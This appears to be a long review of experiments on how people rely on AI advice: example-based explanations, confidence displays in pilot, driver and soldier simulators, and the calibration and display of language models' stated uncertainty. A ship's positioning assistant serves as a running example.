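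In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the effect with photographs of 200 bird species. They cite an earlier experiment in which people who saw examples only from the predicted species accepted 81.5% of the wrong labels. In their own experiment, 33 people saw five images of the predicted species, and 27 saw one image of each of the network's five most likely species. Each person judged 30 labels, drawn from equal pools of correct and wrong ones.

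| | Five images of the predicted species | One image from each of five likely species |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct labels | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Rejected wrong labels | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| Right overall | 54.6% | 64.6% |

Both groups saw five pictures, so the difference comes from which pictures they saw. When the network wrongly called a bird a Caspian tern, five pictures of Caspian terns made the label look right, while pictures of other likely species showed that the bird closely resembled several species.

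People who saw the rival species accepted fewer labels, both correct and wrong, so part of the effect was general doubt. But they were also better at telling correct labels from wrong ones. They accepted correct labels 29 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 13 points for people who saw one-sided examples.

Wrong advice would be rarer in normal use. About half of the labels in the experiment were wrong, but the model was right on 88.6% of the full set of test images. If people accepted and rejected labels at the same rates in normal use, 1,000 images would give these results:

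| Errors per 1,000 images | Predicted species only | Five likely species |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels accepted | 89 | 58 |
| Correct labels rejected | 80 | 179 |
| Total | 169 | 237 |

Showing rival species would cause more errors in total. If both kinds of error were equally harmful, the one-sided display would be better, and accepting every label would be better still. The order reverses once accepting a wrong label is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

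On the ship, if a missed drift is ten times as bad as a needless stay at the desk, the one-sided display would cause about 970 units of harm and the display with rivals about 760. An operator who never left the desk would cause about 890. If operators behaved like these birdwatchers, an assistant with the one-sided display would therefore be worse than no assistant. They might behave differently, since people who encounter fewer errors may also become less suspicious.

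No group in this experiment saw the network's probabilities for the five species. A line reading "Caspian tern 48%, elegant tern 41%" would also reveal a close rival and take less time to read. Pictures, unlike such a list, let people compare the birds themselves and perhaps find that the second label fits better. The experiment doesn't separate this benefit from that of learning that a rival exists.

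Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built classifiers that match parts of an image to parts of stored examples and display the matches to show people where to look. In their study, these matches helped participants reject wrong decisions more accurately than ordinary nearest neighbours did. People and AI together were also more accurate than either alone, on both everyday images and bird images. A ship's screen could similarly show tonight's wind, swell and thruster load beside those of each past evening.

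### Nearest cases and typical cases

Even if the software ignores outcomes when it selects cases, the nearest cases can still favour the advice. For example, a network might classify a carelessly written 7 as a 1. Its nearest neighbours may include the few 1s in the training data that look most like a 7, and these make the error seem reasonable. This may be why similar cases made a network's mistakes look better in *Play MNIST For Me!*, which used handwritten digits.

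*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) tests the remedy of showing examples that are more typical of their class. Its method selected images closer to the centre of the class, as the model represents it, than an ordinary nearest-neighbour search did (average distance 4.14 against 5.55, p < 0.001). Non-experts who saw these images made correct judgements about the model's answers at a rate of 0.70, compared with 0.65 for those who saw ordinary nearest neighbours. Their rate of wrong judgements was 0.17, compared with 0.21, and the improvement came mainly from spotting errors.

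A typical 1 is a plain vertical stroke, so a misread 7 looks out of place beside it. The gain of about five points is modest, and typical cases can't show an operator whether an unusual evening is dangerous. A typical calm evening would show only that the current one is different. To judge the danger, the operator needs to know what happened on other unusual evenings.

### Examples, feature explanations and intuition

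In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked people to think aloud while they made predictions, such as whether someone had a high income. Participants first worked alone, then with an AI system, which showed either how much each attribute had contributed to its prediction or similar examples.

The researchers identified three kinds of intuition that people used when they overruled the AI's advice: intuitions about the answer, about which attributes matter, and about the AI's limits. A person might feel sure that a surgeon earns more than the AI predicts, think the AI gives too much weight to age, or decide that a case is too unusual for any model to judge reliably.

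Similar examples helped more with the last kind. If people with nearly the same age, job and education have very different incomes, the reader can see that these attributes don't determine income and that the AI's advice is a guess. A chart of contributions has no obvious way of showing this, because it gives reasons for the prediction whether or not the prediction is any good. In this study, the charts increased over-reliance and did not improve decisions. Examples led to better decisions than the charts did, and helped people and AI together outperform either alone.

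Users lose this warning if the screen shows something other than the neighbours' outcomes. In the loan experiment in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), for example, the screen showed the three most similar loan requests with the AI's predictions for them, and highlighted any details that differed from the present request. Users can see from this whether the model treats similar people alike. But if an operator saw only that the ship's assistant had also predicted "under 5 m" on three similar evenings, the operator couldn't tell whether the ship had stayed under 5 m on those evenings.

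Wang and Yin (2021) reached a less favourable result for examples in *Are Explanations Helpful?*. In their view, an explanation should help people understand the model, recognise when it is uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. They compared four kinds of explanation with a control group that saw none: nearest neighbours, counterfactuals, each attribute's contribution to a particular prediction, and each attribute's importance to the model overall.

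In one experiment, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area. Each person judged 32 cases, some with high and some with low model confidence, answering once before and once after seeing the model's prediction. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

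An extended version of the research, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022), draws on three experiments and includes a more complex model. Many of the explanations met none of the three aims when people knew little about the subject. When the subject was more familiar, attribute contributions met more of the aims than the other explanations, including nearest neighbours.

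The two research groups disagree about whether examples or attribute contributions are better, and differences in their methods may explain some of the disagreement. A participant who has to comment aloud on each example can't skip it, but someone working through 32 cases online can. Chen and colleagues also focused on decisions, while Wang and Yin gave equal attention to understanding, and a list of contributions explains how a model works more directly than a few past cases do. Neither study had a group that saw a confidence value instead of examples, so a designer can't use either study to choose between those two.

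### Knowledge and time

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations improve decisions when they let a person verify that the advice is correct, but that they rarely do so. A person can easily verify a clue that completes a crossword entry once someone points it out, but cannot easily verify the probability that a defendant will reoffend, whatever the system displays beside it.

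People can use similar cases to check a model's answer only if they can judge the similarity. Most people can tell a bee-eater from a lorikeet, but not a mountain dog from a Gordon setter, or one plot of forest from another with slightly different soil. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) examined this with matched sets of handwritten digits, one in the familiar Western form and one in Kannada, a script from southern India. The study always showed three nearest neighbours, and 43% of the network's answers were wrong. Familiarity with the script greatly changed how correct people thought the answers were and how helpful they found the examples.

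Wang and Yin's participants said they knew more about reoffending, but that doesn't mean they could verify claims about it. Many people have firm and mistaken beliefs about what makes someone reoffend, and a similar case that fits such a belief will seem convincing for the wrong reason.

A lack of knowledge can't explain the result of the skin experiment, because most participants were dermatologists, who are best able to compare two lesions. Time and the choice of images were more likely the obstacles. A clinician with many patients may reasonably prefer four seconds of reading numbers to sixteen seconds of comparing pictures, particularly when the numbers come from a network that is more accurate than most clinicians.

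Similar cases should work better on the ship than in the skin test, because experienced operators can judge whether two evenings are alike, and sixteen seconds of reading is a short delay when the assistant's forecast covers the next fifteen minutes. This applies when an operator is calmly deciding whether to leave the desk, but not during an alarm, when the vessel is already moving and the operator needs an answer at once.

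### Using cases and scores together

A designer doesn't have to choose only one format. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues also tested a combination by computer, without any readers. For each likely species, they multiplied the network's score by a second network's estimate that the bird belonged to the same species as the nearest stored example:

combined score of an answer = network's score × similarity to the nearest case with that answer

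Suppose the ship's network gives "under 5 m" a score of 0.60 and "5 m or more" a score of 0.40. The most similar past evening on which the ship held position is a weak match (0.30), and the most similar one on which it drifted is a close match (0.80). Multiplying each score by its match gives 0.18 for "under 5 m" and 0.32 for "5 m or more", so the advice changes to "5 m or more".

| Share of correct answers | Network's score | Similarity alone | Both |
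|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 85.8% | 87.7% | 88.6% |
| Dogs | 85.8% | 83.4% | 86.3% |

Combining the two sources of information partly corrects the mistakes of each, although the gain on dogs is only half a point. The quality of the similarity measure was crucial. When Nguyen, Chen and colleagues replaced the specially trained network with a standard distance between images, similarity alone identified only 60.2% of the birds correctly.

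People can also combine similar cases with probabilities. The 2021 experiment on everyday images suggests that they sometimes do, since similar images led them to accept some correct labels that had low scores. On a ship, the screen could show a calibrated probability first and let the operator open the most similar past evenings when the probability is close to 91%. Those evenings should include the ones that ended in a drift. At 99% or 60%, the operator would rarely need to look, and could save their time for nights when checking a few cases could change the decision.

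## Simulator studies with pilots, drivers and soldiers

Being able to open similar cases when a probability is borderline helps only if the operator has time to read them. Pilots, drivers and soldiers may have a few seconds, and they also need to keep their eyes on their main task. Simulator studies show whether people use a confidence display in these conditions, and how much it interferes with that task.

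### Pilots with an icing aid

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tailplane can both cause a stall, but the remedies are opposite. For a wing stall, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power. For a tailplane stall, the pilot pulls back and usually reduces power. The wrong choice makes the stall worse, and on an approach the pilot has little height in which to recover.

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* tested two kinds of aid for pilots dealing with in-flight icing. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display, which describes the problem, and nine had a command display, which shows what to do. Each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Pilots with either display handled the ice better than those without an aid when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, they did worse, especially those with the command display.

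McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, examined whether confidence information would help pilots use a decision aid. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with advice from a neural network. Half of them knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its continually updated confidence. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, reports that the first group's fixed figure was 70% and that the second group's display showed the current confidence value and the previous four.

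Pilots who saw updated confidence from the aid had significantly fewer icing-related stalls than those who saw a fixed figure. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. According to Price, the fixed-figure group made twice as many errors and was more likely to follow wrong advice, especially when the workload was high.

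A changing value can help even when the fixed one is perfectly accurate. In an invented example, 28 approaches are split into two equal halves. The aid is right on 90% of the first half and 50% of the second, and a pilot working alone is right 65% of the time. A pilot who knows only the aid's average, 70%, does best by always following it, and gets about 20 approaches right. A pilot who can tell the halves apart follows the aid in the first and decides alone in the second, and gets about 22 right.

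The experiment can't separate the effect of the current confidence value from that of its recent history, because the updated group saw both. A fall from 90% to 60% might make a pilot look again when a steady 60% would not.

It also leaves open how much attention the confidence display takes. The pilots had to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which occurred once per session, and every pilot in both groups missed every failure. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the display added no burden. Price rightly objects that if everyone misses everything, the measure can't reveal a difference between the groups, a problem with any secondary task that is too hard.

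### Telling soldiers how reliable an aid is

A combat identification aid sends a signal from a soldier's rifle to a transponder on another soldier's helmet. A reply identifies the target as a friend. If there is no reply, the aid reports "unknown", and the target may be an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, gave 24 people a simulated combat identification task with an automated aid. The aid's reliability varied, and the researchers told half of the participants how reliable it was. They measured reliance by response bias, the amount of evidence someone needs before calling a target hostile. This measure separates willingness to shoot from the ability to identify the target.

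The right amount of evidence depends on what "unknown" usually means. If both kinds of error were equally bad, a person should answer "hostile" when:

how much likelier the sight is from an enemy than from a friend > share of "unknown" targets that are friends ÷ share that are enemies

If 67% of "unknown" targets are enemies, the threshold is 33 ÷ 67, or about 0.5. If 80% are enemies, it falls to 0.25, so weaker visual evidence is enough. Shooting a friend is usually the worse error, which raises both thresholds.

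Participants' response bias followed the aid's reliability more closely when they knew the reliability figure, so a fixed figure is useful when people would otherwise have to guess. The study with pilots compared a fixed figure with a changing one, and this study compared a fixed figure with none. Together they suggest that a changing figure is best and no figure is worst, but neither study tested all three.

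People can also learn how reliable an aid is by using it. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), participants identified colours with an aid whose reliability either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%. Trust didn't differ between the two groups, but how much they depended on the aid followed its reliability. Users need experience with the aid to learn this way, whereas a live confidence value can warn them before the first error.

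A very simple signal may hardly slow people down. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition while wearing goggles that dimmed their view. An identification aid on the rifle didn't increase their average reaction time by any practical amount. The aid's reliability didn't significantly affect how many threats they missed, although twelve soldiers are too few to rule out an effect.

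### Drivers of automated cars

Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration*, put 59 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself through snow. One group saw seven bars in the instrument panel showing how able the car was to continue, and the other group had no display of this. Drivers with the bars took over faster when they needed to, although they had spent less time looking at the road and more on other activities. They also trusted the car less.

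Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, showed drivers the automation's uncertainty with a single symbol, again while the drivers had other things to do. With the symbol, drivers had more time before a collision when the automation failed, and they better understood that it could fail. Here, however, the symbol increased their trust in the car.

Trust rose in one study and fell in another, although driving improved in both. Both changes can be reasonable. A display that often shows doubt should lower trust in a car that people believed to be infallible. But a warning symbol is also informative when it is absent, and drivers may trust a car more if it warns them before it needs help. Average trust is therefore a poor measure of whether a confidence display works.

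Findings also differ on how much the display burdens its users. In *Automation Transparency*, another driving-simulator study, uncertainty information led to safer takeovers, and eye tracking showed that drivers adjusted where they looked to the level of uncertainty. But the visual display significantly increased their workload and interfered with their other tasks. In *Enhancing driving safety and user experience through unobtrusive and function-specific feedback*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2017) suggest a likely cause, which is that existing displays require regular glances at the instrument panel, so drivers have to keep interrupting the other task or risk missing a change.

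This need not contradict Helldin and colleagues' finding that drivers gained time for other activities, because time spent on a task and performance in it are different measures. A driver who no longer has to watch the road may read for longer but follow the text less well because they keep checking the bars.

### A scout robot that reports its confidence or its observations

Unlike these experiments, *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) compared a confidence value with a description of the evidence, using an online simulation of a military search. It recruited 160 people through Mechanical Turk and analysed the results of 140, only one of whom was a serving member of the armed forces.

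Each participant carried out three missions and had to search eight buildings in each. A robot first scanned each building for chemical weapons, gunmen and suspicious conversations, then reported it as safe or dangerous. The participant could enter at once or first put on protective gear, which took about 30 seconds. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal, and the team then had to search the whole town again.

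The robot came in six versions. Half were always right, and half had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen. Some versions gave only their verdict, others added a confidence value, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment", and the rest described what each of the three sensors had detected. The sensor description took 34 words in the paper's example, compared with seven for the confidence value.

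With the robot that was always right, the additions made no significant difference. The table gives the results for the faulty one.

| | Verdict only | With confidence | With observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| Decisions that followed the robot | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
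| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 5.51 | 5.71 |

The robot's errors affected about one decision in six, so someone who always followed it would have been right about 83% of the time. People who saw only its verdict did worse, because they often overruled it when it was right. Those who saw its confidence did better than 83%. How often people followed the robot didn't differ significantly between the three groups, so the improvement came from choosing better when to follow it.

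Confidence values and observations did not differ significantly on any measure. Each group had only 18 or 19 people, so this doesn't establish that the two are equally good, and the paper doesn't report how long people took to read them. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants could use either one by following a simple rule. For example, a person might ignore the robot's verdict when its confidence was below 75%, or put on the gear whenever the microphone picked up unfriendly voices but the camera detected nothing.

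Both rules depend on how the researchers built the robot. When the camera failed, readings from the other sensors could contradict its readings, which lowered the robot's confidence in its wrong answers. If all three sensors had missed the gunmen, the robot would have been confident and wrong, and its list of observations would also have looked reassuring.

The two additions still differ in what they let a person do next, because only the observations could show that the camera was broken. Wang and colleagues are concerned that people who saw a percentage also felt they understood how the robot decided, although the percentage gave no information about this. A ship operator who saw a falling confidence value could feel the same way and return to the desk without learning which thruster was failing.

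### How long a display takes to read

Price measured reading times directly. Thirty young adults saw 11 displays of confidence and pressed a key to report whether each showed 25%, 50% or 75%. They did this once on its own and once while playing a block-matching game similar to Tetris, which they were told to prioritize. The table shows four of the displays.

| Display | Alone | During the game |
|---|---|---|
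| Pie chart with number | 1.09 s | 1.60 s |
| Pie chart without number | 1.32 s | 1.98 s |
| Labelled category with number | 1.06 s | 2.01 s |
| Happy, neutral or sad face | 1.40 s | 1.90 s |

Of these four displays, the labelled category was the quickest to read when reading was the only task and the slowest during the game. A designer who tested the displays only without the game would have chosen badly for a busy operator. Accuracy also fell significantly during the game for eight of the 11 displays. Adding the number to the pie chart made it faster to read during the game, so more information on the screen doesn't always take longer to read.

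These times cover only recognising one of three known levels. Deciding how to act on the level takes longer, and Price's second experiment suggests that people may not reach that step. She asked 100 young adults to choose a prescription drug plan from 15 options within 45 seconds, with help from an aid. Four groups each saw the aid's confidence in a different format, and a fifth group did not see it. The format had no effect on trust, and the groups that saw the aid's confidence did no better than the group that didn't.

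The study's design may be part of the reason. In half of the trials, the aid was right 67% of the time whatever confidence it displayed, so it was sensible to ignore the display there. But comparing 15 plans is already demanding, and Price argues that extra information may not help when a person has no attention left for it. The pilots and drivers, by contrast, could handle the situation themselves once the display showed them that they had to.

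### Simulated danger and recent evidence

People behave differently when nothing can hurt them. A participant in the robot study who trusted the wrong verdict had to start again, and a pilot who stalled the simulator was unharmed. Problems also occur far more often in simulations than in ordinary work. The pilots met icing on repeated approaches, so they had good reason to keep checking the aid. A ship operator may go weeks without a drift and would probably check the same display less often.

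The aids were also simpler than many current AI systems. Each gave advice on one narrow question, and its errors came from a few causes that the researchers controlled. A modern system may fail in ways that its user doesn't expect and that aren't reflected in its confidence.

Recent work has done little to fill the gap. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review from 2026, concludes that confidence signals work best when they match the system's accuracy. Some of the studies it covers presented confidence in words and others in numbers, but none directly compared the two, and all used simulated AI. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, argue that people working under time pressure must keep adjusting how much they rely on a system as its performance changes. A search for simulator and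 workplace studies from 2024 to 2026 in shipping, aviation, driving and medicine found none that tested case-based explanations on working operators. The TNO interviews with ship operators were the closest match, but their results include no data on the operators' decisions.

### Similar cases under time pressure

Any conclusion about lists of similar cases is therefore an inference. Price's participants took one or two seconds to read a confidence value, while clinicians in the skin-cancer experiment needed about 16 seconds with similar images. A car at 100 km/h covers about 45 metres in 1.6 seconds and 440 metres in 16, so a list of cases is unsuitable for a driver's takeover warning.

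Operators would also have to keep rereading a case-based confidence, because it changes, as did the value that helped the pilots. If the list on the ship's screen changed every 30 seconds, an operator who took 16 seconds to read each version would spend more than half of the time reading, compared with about 5% for a number that took 1.6 seconds. Most operators would soon stop reading the lists and would then miss the one that mattered.

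A designer could avoid this by continuously calculating confidence from similar cases but displaying only the value and its recent trend. The list of cases would open on request and stay fixed while the operator read it. Operators could also study similar cases before a risky operation begins, when they still have time to postpone it.

The command displays that misled pilots are another reason to keep some of the evidence on the screen. "Safe to leave" is a command, whereas "drifted on 2 of 8 similar evenings" describes the situation and leaves the choice to the operator. A wrong description might do less harm than a wrong command, as it did with the status display, but only if the operator can read it quickly enough to form a judgement. A simulator study with ship operators could test this by comparing a changing number with the same number plus a list on request. To measure attention, the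 study would also need a second task that operators sometimes succeed at, unlike detecting the equipment failures, which every pilot missed.

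## Experiments with language models that state their uncertainty

The ship's assistant chooses from a short list of answers and gives each one a softmax score, whereas a language model writes sentences. If the operator asked a language model on the ship whether it was safe to leave the desk, it might reply with a paragraph that is right about the wind but wrong about the bow thruster. A designer has to decide where the confidence value comes from and whether it covers the whole paragraph or only part of it.

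### Three sources of confidence

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, sort the methods by whether they take confidence from word probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, or the model's statements about itself.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, softmax gives every token in the model's vocabulary a probability. Suppose the next word in "The ship will ... its position" has a probability of 0.60 for "hold", 0.30 for "keep" and 0.10 for "lose". If the model writes "hold", that word's probability is 0.60, but "keep" means the same thing here, so the model gives a total probability of 0.90 to the ship staying where it is. A sentence's length also distorts its probability. If each of ten words has a probability of 0.95, the whole sentence has a probability of only 0.60, and a shorter sentence with the same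 meaning would have a higher one.

Developers can avoid both problems by turning the question back into a choice from a list. They ask the model for an answer, then ask whether that answer is true or false, and use the probability it gives to "true" as its confidence.

The software measures agreement by running the same question through the model several times and grouping the replies by meaning. If the ship holds position in eight of ten replies, the confidence is 80%. This works without access to the model's internal probabilities, but ten replies take ten times as much computing as one. The confidence will also be 100% if the model misreads a weather chart the same way every time.

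The third method is to ask the model how sure it is. The model might write "I am 80% sure" or begin with "I'm not certain, but". This takes little compute and works with any language model. However, the 80% is itself generated text, so developers have to check its calibration too.

### How well calibrated they are

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compares a model's word probabilities with its self-reported confidence in the same decisions. In the paper's puzzle task, a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 has to find it among 24 similar ones. The model chose correctly in 53.4% of 554 placements. For the self-report, it divided its confidence among all the available pieces.

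| Source of confidence | Average confidence | Expected calibration error | Ranking score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 97% | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Token probability after temperature scaling | 53% | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Self-report | 55% | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct placement has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The raw probabilities were severely overconfident, and correcting them required a temperature of 16.5, compared with 2 in the ship example. The self-report was much better calibrated, but it didn't rank placements significantly better than either of the other two.

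All three signals were weak. A screen that always showed 53% would have a Brier score of 0.249, slightly better than the self-report's 0.253. The self-report's ranking score was 0.5 on 228 harder placements that the researchers later used in an experiment with people, so it did not help find errors.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model worked on two sets of tasks as an agent, able to use tools such as a web browser or a customer database, and rated its own confidence after finishing each task. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated. They were also generally better at telling their successes from their failures on customer-service tasks, but not on general research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.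 A recent model's average confidence may therefore be close to its actual success rate even when its confidence in a particular answer is a poor guide to whether that answer is correct.

Rabanser and colleagues also ran each task five times. Models that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, even with the settings that control randomness turned down where possible, which is a reason to ask more than once. But neither they nor Poelitz and colleagues used agreement across attempts as a confidence value, so their results don't show how well calibrated it would be.

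### What users believe the model knows

Even a well-calibrated confidence value has no effect if the user never sees it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between users' confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence, taken from its token probabilities. The 301 participants read a question and a model's answer with an explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct without seeing the model's confidence. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now old.

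People who read ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. They were also worse than the models' internal probabilities at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

The researchers then rewrote the explanations in nine versions, combining three levels of stated certainty with three lengths. When the wording matched the model's confidence, so that low-confidence answers opened with a phrase expressing doubt, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

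As in the visual-puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the choice of questions probably explains some of the overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues spread their questions fairly evenly over the models' confidence levels, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. The choice of questions doesn't explain the effect of length, which is a clearer mistake because the longer text gave people no better reason to believe the answer. The experiment measured only beliefs, so it can't show whether better wording leads to better decisions.

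### Uncertainty per word, per relation or per answer

Villavicencio and colleagues tested people's decisions on eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. They analysed results from 192 people without medical jobs, 48 in each of four groups. Everyone saw the same written answers from a language model, four correct and four wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

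One group saw no information about uncertainty. A second saw each word shaded red according to its token probability. The researchers averaged the log-probabilities of a word's tokens, so a word made of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 would have an uncertainty of 24%. A third group saw uncertainty at the relation level, in a diagram of the model's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty. The fourth saw a single bar for the whole answer. The figures for the diagram and the bar came from the model's self-reports.

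| Uncertainty shown | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Per word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |
| Per relation | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Per answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |

Word-level marks raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0% (p ≤ 0.05). Agreement rose by about six percentage points for both correct and wrong answers, so the marks made people more willing to agree without helping them find errors. This may be because most words in a fluent answer have high probabilities. An answer with only a few red words may look mostly safe, even though one of those words could be the wrong drug.

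No display improved accuracy. People rejected 48% of the wrong answers when they saw no uncertainty display, and between 43% and 48% when they saw one. The bar and the diagram made people less confident in their own final answers (4.09 and 3.96 out of 5, compared with 4.25), but their confidence in the AI's answers didn't differ significantly.

The diagram also reduced outside checking. People who saw it clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without uncertainty, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. The size of the drop in clicks is uncertain, because another analysis in the paper reports that the diagram group clicked on 11.8% of correct answers and 20.4% of wrong ones, which can't average 31.8%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram itself as a check. That would be a mistake, because the model produced the arguments,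 the uncertainties and the answer, and may have got them all wrong for the same reason.

Accuracy stayed about the same despite less checking, perhaps because the questions were too hard for a quick search to settle. On questions that a search could answer, fewer searches could mean more errors. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the level of detail, since the heat map, diagram and bar also differ in layout and in how the researchers obtained the numbers. The researchers argue that each level needs its own method in practice, which is reasonable for comparing whole designs.

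### Explaining the verdict or the uncertainty

A model can also explain in words why it is uncertain. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations with 208 people in a fact-checking task. Sun, one of the researchers, also presents the experiment in a chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

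Participants saw eight claims, for example that a windmill can never generate as much energy as went into building it. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. They could open the two documents the model had based its verdict on.

One group also read an explanation of the uncertainty, which listed passages that agreed or conflicted with the claim and showed whether each had raised or lowered the model's certainty. Another group read an explanation of the verdict, and the third saw only the verdict and the percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. In the table below, a decision is right if the person used a correct verdict or didn't use a wrong one.

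| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct verdicts | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Right decisions | 69.6% | 68.3% | 68.7% |
| Confidence in own decision (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 5.70 | 5.78 |
| Trust in the system (10 to 50) | 33.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

Reliance didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.16), whether the verdicts were right or wrong. Neither did confidence (p = 0.65) or trust. People rated the explanation of the verdict as more useful than no explanation, making it another popular format that didn't change decisions.

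The explanation of uncertainty had little chance to help in this experiment, because Warren and colleagues chose the claims so that correct and wrong verdicts had high certainty equally often. The percentage therefore did not indicate whether a verdict was right, and an explanation of it could help only by drawing attention to a conflict in the documents. People still followed the percentage, using 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty.

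The documents probably influenced participants' decisions more than the explanations did. Participants named the documents as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else, and only three of the 208 opened none. Both kinds of explanation reduced reading, as the diagram had reduced searching in the medical experiment. But more than half of the people with explanations still opened every document, probably because the documents were one click away on the same screen.

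### Doubt in the wrong places

Poelitz and colleagues asked 210 people to judge recorded puzzle moves. In most groups, people saw only the AI's message and not the piece it had placed. They decided whether to accept the move or step in.

| What people saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's ordinary message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
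| Description, with doubt added to about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with doubt added when the model's self-report was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Ordinary message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the ordinary message, people couldn't tell correct moves from wrong ones. Expressions of doubt helped a great deal when the researchers, who knew the answers, attached them only to wrong moves, which no real system could do. When the researchers instead used the model's own uncertainty to decide where to express doubt, people did worse than with the description alone. They accepted slightly fewer wrong moves but rejected many more correct ones.

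The puzzle result qualifies the advice to match a model's wording to its confidence. Matching them helped in the question-answering experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, where the models had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the puzzle, the model's self-reported confidence did not separate right moves from wrong ones among those that people judged. Before adding phrases such as "I'm not certain" to a product, a developer should check that they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

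The precise description could reveal an error without a confidence value. If someone asks for a pink spiral and the AI reports placing a blue one, the mistake is obvious. A ship's assistant that wrote "I assumed both bow thrusters are working" would give the operator a similar chance to correct the assumption.

### Deciding when to let the AI answer

People sometimes have to decide whether to use a model before seeing its answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in a quiz tournament with 16 AI agents and 23 experienced players in nine teams. Each team chose two agents for a game. In one kind of round, an agent could answer for the team unless the team had muted it. In the other, the team gave its own answer, then saw the agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and made a final choice.

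Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their agents than they would have by leaving them on. But only 9% of the muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came later, often after wrong answers had lost the team points.

In the second kind of round, the teams' own answers were right 42.8% of the time, those of a randomly chosen agent 59.4%, and the final answers 81.7%. Teams seldom cited the confidence scores as their reason for a choice, and when they did, they were right only 52.3% of the time. The agents came from different developers, so one agent's 90% confidence could mean something different from another's. Even if a score helps rank one model's answers, it may be useless for choosing between two models.

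Teams relied much more on agreement between the two agents. Gor and colleagues report that decisions based on agreement were always right, but also that teams abandoned their own correct answer more than 10% of the time when both agents gave the same wrong answer. Agreement also misled teams that started with a wrong answer. When one agent shared their mistake and the other was right, they failed to switch 64.5% of the time.

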